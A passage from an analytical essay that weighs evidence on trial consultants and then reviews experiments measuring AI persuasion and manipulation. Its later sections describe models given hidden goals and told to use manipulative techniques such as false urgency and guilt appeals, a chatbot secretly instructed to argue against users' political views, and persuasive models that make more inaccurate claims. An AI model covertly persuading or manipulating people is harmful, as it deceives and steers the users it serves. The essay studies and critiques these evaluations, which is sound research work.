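| Pennington and Hastie | Randomised experiment, 130 students | Order of each side's evidence | Guilty verdicts from 31% to 78% | Recorded summary of a murder case, no deliberation |
| Chapman and Bornstein | Randomised experiment, 56 mock jurors | Sum requested, $100 to $1 billion | Larger requests led to larger awards | Invented injury case |
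| Bystranowski and colleagues | Meta-analysis of 29 studies | A number that people heard before deciding | 0.40 standard deviations against no number; 0.62 for high against low (both corrected) | Civil and criminal cases, lay people and professionals |
| Campbell and colleagues | Randomised experiment | Plaintiff's request and the defence's reply | High request raised awards; no reply was an effective answer to it | Shortened malpractice trial |
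| Diamond and colleagues | Observation of real deliberations | Requests that lawyers chose themselves | Less influence on pain and suffering than on more objective losses | Civil juries in Arizona |
| Anderson and Heaton | Assignment by rota, 3,157 defendants | Public defender or appointed lawyer | Life sentences down 16 points; murder convictions down 5 to 11 points (uncertain) | Philadelphia murder cases, including pleas |
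| Iyengar | Random assignment | Public defender or appointed lawyer | Sentences 16% shorter | US federal criminal cases |
| Abrams and Yoon | Random assignment | One more year of experience | Sentences 1.7% shorter | Public defenders in Clark County, Nevada |

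## Whether trial consultants change outcomes

Researchers could fairly compare Philadelphia's public defenders with its appointed lawyers because a clerk used a log book to assign cases in rotation. Clients choose and pay for their own trial consultants, so it is much harder to tell what the consultants add.

Consultants predict which way prospective jurors lean, advise on whom to remove, and help the lawyer present a better case. A consultant might be good at spotting hostile jurors and still change no verdicts, because the lawyer can remove so few of them. There is some evidence that consultants can predict jurors' leanings, but only weak evidence that their advice on removals changes verdicts, and almost none on whether they improve the lawyer's case.

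### Why win rates prove little

Some consultants advertise how often their clients win, and several famous early trials went well for the side that social scientists helped. When North Carolina tried Joan Little, a Black inmate, for murder, a team led by the psychologist John McConahay helped her lawyers choose the jury, which acquitted her after barely an hour. But Cleary recounts that the team also helped move the trial out of a county where surveys had found unusually strong racism. The new location may explain the acquittal just as well as the choice of jurors does.

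Clients who hire consultants also differ from those who don't. They can probably afford better lawyers, and a lawyer careful enough to bring in a social scientist is likely to be careful about everything else. In high-stakes civil suits, both sides usually have a consultant, according to Cleary. One side has to lose, so consultants in those trials win about half the time regardless of how good they are.

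Settlements distort win rates further. Suppose a firm works on 100 cases, and the client has an 80 per cent chance of winning at trial in half of them and a 30 per cent chance in the other half. If all 100 went to trial, the clients would win 55. Now suppose that mock trials identify the weak cases and 40 of those clients settle. Of the 60 cases that still go to trial, the clients win about 43, or 72 per cent. The firm's win rate has risen by 17 points, although its work has not changed any verdict. Its forecasts may have served the 40 clients who settled very well, but they did not persuade any jurors.

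Outsiders can't easily correct for any of this. Pacific Standard's *The Unscientific Science of Jury Selection* points out that consultants don't have to disclose that they worked on a case, so researchers can't simply list the trials with and without them. Verdict records are also incomplete. According to Diamond (2006), *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare*, most commercial services that collect verdicts depend on lawyers to report them, and these services undercount defence wins and low awards.

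### Predicting how a juror leans

Researchers can test predictions of jurors' votes without knowing who won the trial. They ask people about themselves, show them a case, and check whether their answers predicted their votes. Cleary reports that jurors' demographic and personality traits explain at most 15 per cent of the variation in verdicts. In an experiment published in 1980, researchers gathered information about 367 actual jurors and played them recordings of four simulated trials. The information explained between 5 and 16 per cent of the variation in the jurors' verdict preferences.

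Cleary concludes that selection has little room to make a difference, but a small share of variance can be more useful than it sounds. Suppose half of all jurors favour each side, and a consultant who assigns half of them to each side is right about a fraction *a* of them. The share of variance that the consultant's predictions explain is then

(2*a* − 1)²

A coin toss predicts 50 per cent of jurors correctly (*a* = 0.5) and explains none of the variance. A method that explains 5 per cent of the variance predicts about 61 per cent of jurors correctly, and one that explains 15 per cent predicts about 69 per cent correctly.

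The useful traits also change from case to case, which is a bigger problem. According to Cleary, occupation, sex, income, religion and age have no consistent effects, and the effects of personality are not much more consistent. For example, people who believe that the world is basically just may punish a defendant harshly or blame the victim. Diamond's *Scientific Jury Selection* (1990) also reports that researchers had found no profile of a good juror for the defence, the plaintiff or the prosecution that held across cases. A consultant therefore has to do new research for each trial.

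In *Juror Selection*, Horowitz (1980) tested whether statistical jury selection works better than a lawyer's intuition. He recruited 48 law students to play defence lawyers and 69 evening students at the University of Toledo to play jurors. Some of the law students learned conventional selection, and the others learned to use statistical relationships between people's characteristics and their verdicts. Each law student read a summary of one of four criminal cases, questioned the jurors, and tried to select those most likely to acquit. The jurors then listened to a recording of the case and gave individual verdicts.

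The statistical method worked better when the relationships were strong, and intuition worked better when they were weak or absent, but neither was better overall. With four cases and two methods, there were only about six lawyers for each combination, so Horowitz could have missed a moderate advantage for either method. To use his result, a lawyer also needs to know in advance which kind of case she has. Ten years later, Diamond wrote that nobody had found a way to identify the cases in which scientific selection would help.

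Lawyers' intuition is a low standard for scientific jury selection to beat. Cleary cites research in which trial lawyers did no better than undergraduates at selecting jurors. In *The Utility of Scientific Jury Selection* (2011), Lieberman reviewed three decades of studies and concluded that the scientific approach may have some use, but that flaws in the research prevented a clear answer. He called for better evaluations.

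### Three consultants against two computer programs

In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test that had been missing. They recruited 410 mock jurors online and asked about their backgrounds, experiences and attitudes. The jurors then read a summary of a wrongful-termination case, in which a worker claims to have been fired illegally, and chose the plaintiff, the defence or neither. Three professional consultants read the jurors' answers and the case materials without knowing the verdicts, and separately labelled each juror as leaning towards the plaintiff or the defence. Murthy and colleagues used the majority label for each juror.

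Two computer programs also predicted how the jurors would vote. One was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees (each a chain of simple questions about the juror). The other, k-nearest neighbours, finds earlier jurors who gave similar answers and predicts that the new juror will vote as most of them did. Both programs learned from the answers and verdicts of 273 jurors. Murthy and colleagues then scored the programs' and consultants' predictions for the other 137.

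The consultants were right about 69.3 per cent of these jurors and the random forest about 81.8 per cent. To judge either figure, we need to know how well someone could do without reading a single questionnaire. That depends on how many of the 137 favoured the plaintiff, which we can work out from two other results. The consultants spotted 75.6 per cent of the plaintiff's supporters (their recall), and 72.0 per cent of the people they labelled as supporters really were (their precision). If *P* is the number of supporters, the consultants missed 0.244*P* of them and wrongly labelled

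0.756*P* × (1 / 0.720 − 1) = 0.294*P*

other people as supporters. That makes 0.538*P* mistakes. They made 42 mistakes in all, so *P* = 42 / 0.538, or 78. About 57 per cent of the test jurors favoured the plaintiff, and anyone who always guessed "plaintiff" would have been right that often. The counts for the programs follow in the same way.

| Method | Right, of 137 jurors | Plaintiff's supporters spotted, of 78 | Defence supporters spotted, of 59 |
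|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess plaintiff | 78 (56.9%) | 78 | 0 |
| Majority of three consultants | 95 (69.3%) | 59 | 36 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 109 (79.6%) | 69 | 40 |
| Random forest | 112 (81.8%) | 67 | 45 |

The consultants had some skill. They got 17 more jurors right than the constant guess did. Of the 55 people they labelled as defence supporters, they were right about 36, which would rarely happen by chance. But the random forest got 17 more right than the consultants. When the two disagreed, the random forest was right 21 times and the consultants four times.

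Murthy and colleagues say that the consultants and the programs worked with identical information. Both had the same 137 questionnaires, but the programs had also learned from 273 people who had already judged this case. Nothing in the study's description suggests that the consultants saw those people's verdicts. A consultant who learned that people hostile to diversity initiatives had mostly voted for the employer might have done much better. The study therefore shows that programs with data from this case did better than consultants with experience from other cases, but not that a program beats a consultant who has the same data. Northgate could buy such data too, since law firms already hire online mock juries much larger than 273.

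The programs also had an unusually informative questionnaire. One of the random forest's most useful questions was which side would have a harder time convincing the juror, which is close to asking for the verdict. A judge may not allow so many direct questions. When Murthy and colleagues limited the random forest to eight randomly chosen questions, its average accuracy fell to 71.4 per cent, about the same as the consultants'. But a consultant in court can watch people answer and ask follow-up questions, which these three couldn't do.

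The study also covers only one case, and its three consultants can't represent a profession. Murthy and colleagues say they excluded jurors who chose neither side, but the 273 and the 137 add up to all 410 people who filled in the questionnaire. Perhaps nobody chose "neither", or perhaps the 410 are those who remained after the exclusions. Undecided people are presumably the hardest to predict, so excluding them would make every method look more accurate than it would be in court.

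The paper's account of earlier evaluations is also unreliable. It cites Lecci and colleagues (2004) and Seltzer (2006) for doubts about whether consultants do better than chance or a lawyer's intuition, but it gives Seltzer's article the title of Diamond's 1990 article. It credits Lecci and colleagues with the point that consultants should have to prove their methods work, which is reasonable even if that attribution is wrong.

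Adding race and gender to the questionnaires did not improve either program's accuracy. If that holds in other cases, lawyers have even less excuse for removing jurors for their race or gender, which the law already forbids.

### From predictions to verdicts

Northgate's lawyer can remove only a few people, which limits how much even an excellent prediction can change the jury. Suppose half of the local population favours Rivera and 12 people are sitting in the jury box. The lawyer removes three people the consultant has labelled as Rivera's supporters, and three people chosen at random replace them. Removing three people at random would remove 1.5 of her supporters on average. A consultant who is right 69 per cent of the time would remove about 2.1, so Rivera would have about 0.6 fewer supporters on the jury on average.

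That small change can matter in a close case. If jurors vote independently, Rivera's chance of starting with at least seven votes falls from 39 to 27 per cent. With the random forest's accuracy it would fall to 21 per cent, and with perfect predictions to 15. But if 80 per cent of the population favoured her, her chance would start at 98 per cent, and the consultant's three removals would lower it by only a percentage point or two. Rivera's lawyer can also remove people, and if her side has an equally good consultant, the two sets of removals roughly cancel out.

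These figures overstate what a consultant adds, because they compare the consultant's choices with removing jurors at random. A lawyer working alone might already spot an obviously biased juror, such as the man who mutters about greedy cyclists. According to FindLaw's *Review of Neil and Dorit Kressel's Stack and Sway*, the Kressels say a consultant can help most when the evidence does not strongly favour one side, jurors' observable characteristics predict their leanings in ways that are not obvious, and the lawyers are allowed to ask many questions. Few trials are likely to meet all of these conditions. Neil Kressel, a psychologist, told Pacific Standard that scientific selection works "not very well".

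There is little evidence from real trials on whether consultants change outcomes. Zeisel and Diamond's reconstructed juries suggest that removing prospective jurors sometimes changes a verdict, but their study examined lawyers' challenges, not consultants' advice. *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition* concludes that bias in American criminal juries may have more sources than race alone. Such bias could give consultants something to look for, but the paper's conclusion doesn't show that they find it.

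The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from capital trials, in which a defendant may face the death penalty. Michael Nietzel and Ronald Dillehay studied these trials for years, including in Nietzel, Dillehay and Himelein (1987), *Effects of voir dire variations in capital trials*. The figures people usually quote from Nietzel and Dillehay's work cover 31 trials. Juries recommended death in 61 per cent of the trials where the defence had no consultant and in 33 per cent of those where it had one.

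Chance could explain the whole 28-point gap, because the margin of error would be about 34 points even if the trials had divided evenly between the two groups. Defence teams that obtained a consultant may also have had more money, more experience or more sympathetic clients. In Philadelphia, an entire defence team with investigators and expert witnesses reduced life sentences by 16 points, so a 28-point effect from a consultant alone would be surprising.

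Consultants reply that critics misunderstand the purpose of jury selection. In *Weird Science*, Broda-Bahm (2012), a consultant and former president of the American Society of Trial Consultants, says that nobody in his trade can determine a verdict or claims to. He points out that lawyers can only remove jurors, not pick them. The consultant estimates each person's risk of bias, mostly from attitudes relevant to the case, and helps the lawyer remove the people most likely to be biased. Broda-Bahm thinks this is fairer than the older habit of judging people by race, sex or age.

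A consultant can be useful without being able to forecast the verdict, as he says, but an estimate of the risk of bias is still a prediction that researchers can check. If the people a consultant rates as high risks vote against the client no more often than everyone else, the ratings are worthless. Murthy and colleagues' three consultants would pass that test, though by less than the programs would.

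### Improving the case

Many consultants say that jury selection is a minor part of their work. Rich Matthews called it the least important thing they do and told the ABA Journal that the bigger jobs come earlier, when consultants try to help resolve the dispute before trial. In *Trial Consulting*, Posey and Wrightsman (2005) call the term "jury selection" a misnomer and describe many other services. So even well-run studies of selection can't settle whether consultants are worth their fees.

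There are good reasons to think this other work could matter. Putting evidence in story order changed many mock jurors' verdicts in Pennington and Hastie's experiment, and the sum a lawyer requests can change an award. A client should benefit if a consultant notices that the lawyer's story is hard to follow, or talks her out of a foolish damages figure. But these experiments measured the effects of changes the researchers had already chosen, so they don't show that consultants find equally good changes, or that lawyers would have missed them without help.

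No controlled study seems to have measured whether trial consultants change outcomes. Cleary noted a lack of research on the newer consulting techniques, and nothing since has clearly filled the gap. Lawyers and insurers offer only impressions. A Massachusetts defence lawyer told Rabb that his opponents in a brain-injury trial had gathered social media posts, property records and employment details on the prospective jurors within an hour of seeing the list, and he was sure they knew more than he did. Insurers blame such tools for rising awards and may be right, but awards could also be rising because injuries cost more to treat or because jurors have become angrier with companies.

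A successful rehearsal is not good evidence either, even when the firm counts votes carefully. Suppose a consultant tests five equally good themes on 50 mock jurors each, and half of all possible jurors would side with the client under any of them. By chance alone, the most successful theme will on average win about 58 per cent of its jurors. The consultant can honestly report that it beat the average by eight points, even though it is no better than the other four. To find out whether the improvement is real, the consultant would have to test the winning theme again on new people, alongside the lawyer's original version.

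A study of consultants' advice would not be difficult to run. Researchers could collect closing arguments for the same case from 20 lawyers and have consultants revise ten of them, chosen at random. The other ten lawyers would spend the same number of hours revising their own, because the extra time might help as much as a consultant does. Actors could then deliver all 20 on film to mock jurors who don't know which ones consultants revised. If the consultants' versions won more votes, that would be the first solid evidence that their advice works.

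### Research that stays private

Consulting firms may have better evidence than academics, since they have run thousands of mock trials. If they recorded their predictions and compared them with the verdicts, they could report how accurate the predictions were. But the research belongs to paying clients, and a client has little reason to publish the weaknesses of its own case. According to a review of Posey and Wrightsman's *Trial Consulting*, a main theme of the book is that the profession must do research and share the evidence if it wants social scientists to find it credible.

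Heise and Heise (2026), in *Jury Consultants and Empirical Social Science*, ask how open trial consultants' work should be. They place the question within a wider debate about the integrity of social science, in which some people want one set of rules for all research and others want different rules for different kinds. They think private work for a client poses less of a threat than published research does. But because it aims to influence trials, they think it should still get some scrutiny, especially when it consists of mock juries and surveys.

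They propose to fix this through the contract between the consultant and the client rather than through a universal code. The contract might, for instance, require the consultant to hand over the raw data, disclose every mock jury and not only the encouraging ones, and write down a forecast before the trial begins. They also want law schools to train lawyers better, because a client who can't judge research won't know what to demand.

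This would protect Northgate from a consultant who shows it only the best of five themes, but it would do much less for anyone else. If the contract keeps the results confidential, the next client starts with no more evidence than Northgate had, and researchers still can't tell whether consultants in general are any good. A firm that wanted to prove its worth could publish its forecasts after the cases ended, with the names removed. Clients could require this when hiring a firm, although each would be paying for knowledge that mostly benefits others.

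### Testing what sellers claim about AI persuasion

A company that sells an AI model for writing persuasive arguments could make the same weak claims as a trial consultant. The number of mock jurors who sided with the plaintiff after reading the model's closing argument would mean little without a baseline. In Murthy and colleagues' case, about 57 per cent favoured the plaintiff with no model involved. Testimonials from customers who won their trials would be no better, because those customers chose to buy the product and may have had strong cases.

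Despite its flaws, Murthy and colleagues' study is a useful guide to designing a better test. They scored each method on jurors whose verdicts were not used to make its predictions, so nobody could adjust a prediction to fit. To test a persuasive AI model similarly, an independent researcher would have the company submit its final argument before recruiting any jurors. The researcher would then randomly assign jurors to read either that argument or a baseline, without telling them who or what wrote it.

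The choice of baseline matters most. A customer needs to know whether the model beats the closing argument the lawyer would have given anyway. Someone worried about misuse might instead compare the model with a competent human persuader who has the same time and information, to learn whether it gives a manipulator anything new. In either case, the company should have to report every test it ran, because 20 tests of a useless model at the usual 5 per cent significance level would produce about one false positive on average.

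## How AI persuasion is measured today

Most published tests of AI persuasion include a randomly assigned comparison group, which trial consultants often leave out. They are also much larger than mock-jury experiments, because a model can hold thousands of conversations at once and people can take part from home. But nearly all are one-sided, meaning that nobody argues the other side.

### Before, after and a control group

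Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can persuade people that their city should lower its speed limit. They ask 1,000 people how much they agree, on a scale from 0 to 100, and divide them at random into two groups of 500. One group spends ten minutes in a text chat with a model instructed to argue for the lower limit. The other, the control group, chats with a model about something unrelated. Everyone then answers the question again.

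| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat | 48 | 60 |
| Control | 50 | 51 |

The simplest estimate of the treatment effect compares the second answers, which gives 60 − 51 = 9 points. Without the control group, researchers might credit the model with the whole rise from 48 to 60, although some people would have changed their answers anyway. In this example the first group also happened to start two points lower, so 9 is probably a little too small. Researchers can correct for that with

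effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − *b* × (*B*₁ − *B*₀)

where *B* and *A* are the averages before and after, 1 marks the persuasive chat and 0 the control group. The number *b* is how much higher a person's second answer tends to be for each extra point on the first. If *b* is 0.8, the corrected effect is 9 − 0.8 × (−2) = 10.6 points.

Asking for a first opinion also makes the estimate more precise. If answers typically vary by 25 points from person to person, the margin of error on the simple comparison is about 3.1 points. If first and second answers correlate at 0.8, correcting for the first answer cuts that margin to about 1.9 points. Reaching the same margin without the correction would take nearly three times as many people.

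The control group can't correct for politeness. After ten minutes with a model plainly set up to persuade them, participants may give the answer they think the researchers hope for, and nobody in the control group feels that pressure.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points. Conversation itself seems to matter, because chatting with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote.

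These models are now old, so the comparisons between methods are more useful than the absolute figures. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and used another model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims. On a sample of 198 messages, that model's accuracy ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate |
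|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Rose among models with the same later training |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.5 | Fell by 12.5 points |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies (open models) | +2.3 | Fell by 2.2 points |
| Further training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 (could be chance) | Rose by 4.9 points |
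| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | Fell from 78 to 62 per cent for the newer GPT-4o |

Giving models personal information about the listener made them only about 0.4 points more persuasive, though many people fear that models will tailor their arguments to each listener's personality and politics. Telling models to use moral appeals, or to draw out the listener's own views first, worked less well than telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Telling them to use facts and evidence worked best, and across the instructions, models that made more checkable claims tended to persuade more.

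Overall, the checking model rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate. In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points, but almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in an average conversation. The falsehoods may not have caused the extra persuasion, as a model required to produce many facts may run out of true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive.

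A later experiment helps explain why the number of claims might matter. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave newer models and 56 elite competitive debaters the same task. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it 4.6 points more. But a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models went from making about 37 checkable claims per conversation to 12, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

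The models' advantage therefore depended on how much they could write and how quickly. Because the limit changed the length, speed and content of the replies together, the experiment doesn't show that the claims themselves were responsible. The models and debaters also had separate listeners and never faced each other, so the experiment can't show which would win an argument in front of the same person.

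Both studies tested whether the effects last. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, among people who replied when contacted again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be chance. The models' remaining 1.9 points are some evidence that people weren't only being polite, but an immediate result is a poor guide to what someone will think at an election the following year.

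### Opinions and actions

People may change their answer on a scale without doing anything differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured whether people signed a real petition after a model argued for it. There were eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and submit the form. The study ran two experiments with a total of 14,779 UK adults. A persuasive chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

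The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, instructing the models to give information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for raising support for the petition, but the worst for getting people to sign it. It still raised signing by 16 points, while a strategy that combined all the others raised it by 24. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A test that measured only opinions would have missed much of the models' effect on those supporters.

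The researchers also report no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, but their experiments compared too few conditions to rule one out. The first compared only 15 combinations of model and instructions, so its correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value as high as about 0.55. The second compared only eight strategies. A safer conclusion is that nobody should assume the two effects are correlated.

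Donations provide a similar test. In the comparison with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or a professional fundraiser. Those who talked to the model gave about 15p more on average. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either persuader.

### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

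None of these studies was designed to separate manipulation from honest persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, tried to do so with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran experiments on public policy, personal finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. In the first, the model had a hidden goal, such as making someone oppose a policy, and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques. In the second, it had the same kind of goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone. The third group read on-screen cards that favoured one side.

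After giving their final opinion, participants faced decisions that seemed to have real consequences:

- In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate some of a bonus worth $3 in the US to a campaign group.
- In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their choice.
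- In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements. They could then ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, which the researchers explained afterwards.

Akbulut and colleagues measure two things. *Efficacy* is how often people changed their beliefs or acted in line with the model's goal, compared with the people who read cards. *Propensity* is how often the model used any of eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Another model counted these techniques in the policy conversations. They appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the first model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was not.

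The researchers express efficacy as an odds ratio. If 30 per cent of card readers changed sides and 46 per cent of chat users did, the odds ratio would be

(0.46 / 0.54) / (0.30 / 0.70) = 2.0

The model did best in finance, where both chat groups beat the cards on changes of belief and on staking the bonus. It also beat the cards on most policy outcomes. It did worst in health, where the version without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen what people already believed.

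The cards may partly explain the weak result in health. They were also persuasive, so the study measures how much a chat adds to one-sided reading, whereas the political studies compared a persuasive chat with no persuasive chat. The health cards, which claimed to quote ordinary people who had tried the supplements, were unusually effective.

The comparison between the two chat groups is the most informative because only the model's instructions differed. Telling the model to manipulate more than tripled the frequency of manipulative techniques in the policy conversations but had no detectable effect on any policy outcome. It did make the model more persuasive on some beliefs in finance and health. Most of the measured effect therefore seems to come from ordinary argument, and the study gives little evidence that the manipulative techniques worked.

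People were less likely to do what the model was pushing them to do in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. But the researchers did not assign these appeals at random, and the model may have used guilt because a person was already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues also conclude that results from one country may not hold in another, because participants in India differed from those in the UK and US on almost every outcome. This is plausible, but their test doesn't establish it. They compared how often each outcome occurred in each country, not how much more often it occurred there with the model than with the cards. If people in India were more willing to sign petitions in general, the test would show a difference even if the model had the same effect everywhere.

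### Persuasion in laboratories' safety frameworks

Some AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), was published in April and lists harmful manipulation as one of three areas of misuse, alongside cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The concern is that someone could use a highly manipulative model to cause large-scale harm.

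For each area, Google DeepMind defines a "critical capability level", at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company tests new models before their first release, and sets a lower alert threshold to warn that a model may soon reach the critical level. If a model reaches that level, the company must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the public. It may consider whether other public models are equally capable when it makes that judgement. The April version also introduced an earlier tier for significant but less severe risks, but the company has not yet applied it to manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) calls its critical level for manipulation "exploratory".

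The manipulation results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) come from the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Because researchers can't ethically test whether a model could ruin people's finances, they measure what happens to a few dollars, which is far less than the harm the framework is meant to prevent. To estimate large-scale harm from an odds ratio, the company would also need to know how many people a manipulator could reach, how long the effect would last and what the manipulator could have done without the model. Google DeepMind acknowledges in the framework that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

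In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI also assesses harmful manipulation, alongside cyber attacks and weapons, under its own framework. Akbulut and colleagues cite documents in which Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI refer to manipulation or related ideas, but such a reference is a weaker commitment than a threshold that can delay a release.

Some evaluators test persuasion on other models instead of people. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which counts persuasion and manipulation among its main risk areas, measured how far models could change other models' opinions. Its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), found that recent reasoning models were considerably better at this than earlier ones.

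Tests without human participants are cheap enough to repeat in many settings. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how much they manipulated in five tasks, including a sales conversation and a debate in front of three jurors played by models. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055, and the model that was most manipulative in the debate was the least manipulative in sales. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but a laboratory that tests a model in one setting has little reason to assume that the result holds in others.

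### What these tests lack compared with a trial

Northgate's lawyer knows that Rivera's lawyer has had months to prepare and will answer every argument. The models in these human studies face only the listener, who has usually not prepared. In the comparison with expert persuaders, people were very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense of having been lied to had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. An opposing advocate might expose those claims, and a test that included one would show how much of the persuasive effect remains.

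A trial also has a fixed body of evidence. Northgate's lawyer can't win by mentioning 37 new facts in her closing argument, because she has to work from the testimony and exhibits. In the AI studies, models could introduce any claim, true or false, which may explain much of their success. So we can't tell much from these results about how a model would do with a closed case file. It might still do well, since Pennington and Hastie changed many verdicts just by rearranging the evidence.

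Speed would also matter less in court. The models' replies averaged 294 words, or about two minutes of speech, and a lawyer can prepare a closing argument of that length in advance. If the models had an advantage over debaters because they produced text faster, they should lose much of it when both sides have equal time to speak.

Participants in the AI studies also decide alone, usually within minutes of the chat. They don't have to defend their new opinion to 11 other people, as jurors would, some of whom may know that a claim is false. Discussion could weaken the model's effect, or strengthen it if the group starts out evenly divided.

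The last difference is that a jury's verdict binds the parties, while signing a petition or giving away a few pounds commits people to much less. But mock juries don't make binding decisions either, and some of the AI studies are more realistic than most jury research in this respect. A person who gives real money to charity makes a small but real decision, whereas a mock juror can award Rivera $3 million without any money changing hands.

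### The case for testing private conversations

People who ask a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine have no opposing advocate, agreed record or jury. They may return to the same chatbot every day for years. If AI will mostly influence people this way, a trial is the wrong model for measuring its persuasion. Adding an opponent to the test would make the measured effect reassuringly small, but the result wouldn't apply to these users.

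I think this argument is right about many uses of AI, but it doesn't follow that the usual experiments measure private persuasion well. They lack the repetition, and they guarantee a long conversation on the chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that guarantee. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks:

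- For the first group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
- The second group used the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The third also used the ordinary chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

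The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a government basic income of $1,500 a month, these would have been shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

One reason for the small effect is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the first group had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot. Even then, 40 per cent never saw it mentioned. Assignment to the first group raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. Velez and colleagues used the same adjustment as Anderson and Heaton did for defendants who switched lawyers:

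0.034 / 0.51 = 0.07

So even people who met the arguments moved by only about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation.

Timing probably explains part of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but some people in the first group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among people whose chats had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the adjusted effect was 0.14, although this group was not randomly selected. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation where it came up, compared with 212 in the open chat. Secrecy also had a drawback, as people in the first group were somewhat more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it.

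The experiment makes it seem less likely that a company could quietly change its users' politics by repeating a message. It is less reassuring about subjects that users raise themselves. People rarely ask a chatbot about basic income, but someone who asks which loan to take gives it a chance to persuade them and expects a long answer. The instructions were also deliberately mild. A company could instead train a model to persuade, or push one political direction across many subjects, though outsiders might detect that more easily.

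To estimate the effect on a whole population, researchers have to multiply the effect of a conversation by the share of people who have one. If one voter in 100 had an open conversation as effective as the one in this experiment, the overall shift would be about 0.2 percentage points. That could decide a very close election, but it is a hundredth of the figure a survey experiment would report.

Not all AI persuasion will be private and one-sided, however. Rival campaigns try to persuade the same voters, and competing companies pitch to the same buyers. If both campaigns in an election use chatbots, a voter may hear from both in the same week, which puts her in much the same position as a juror.

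## Language models in place of human jurors

Studying voters who hear from two campaigns, or jurors who hear from two lawyers, is expensive because researchers have to recruit and pay a new person for every conversation. If Northgate's lawyer wanted to test 20 closing arguments on 600 people each, she would need 12,000 mock jurors. *Simulate Jurors. Predict Outcomes*, a sales page for jury-simulation software, says that human mock trials take months to organise and cost too much to repeat often. A language model could play all 12,000 jurors within hours, and repeat the test the next day with one sentence of a closing changed. AI developers have the same reason to be interested, since they release new models too often to recruit thousands of people to test each one.

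The column *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?* adds that simulated jurors don't get tired, lose focus or forget information. That might help them reach better verdicts, but it is a drawback when rehearsing a trial, because the real jurors will do all three.

### Building a simulated juror

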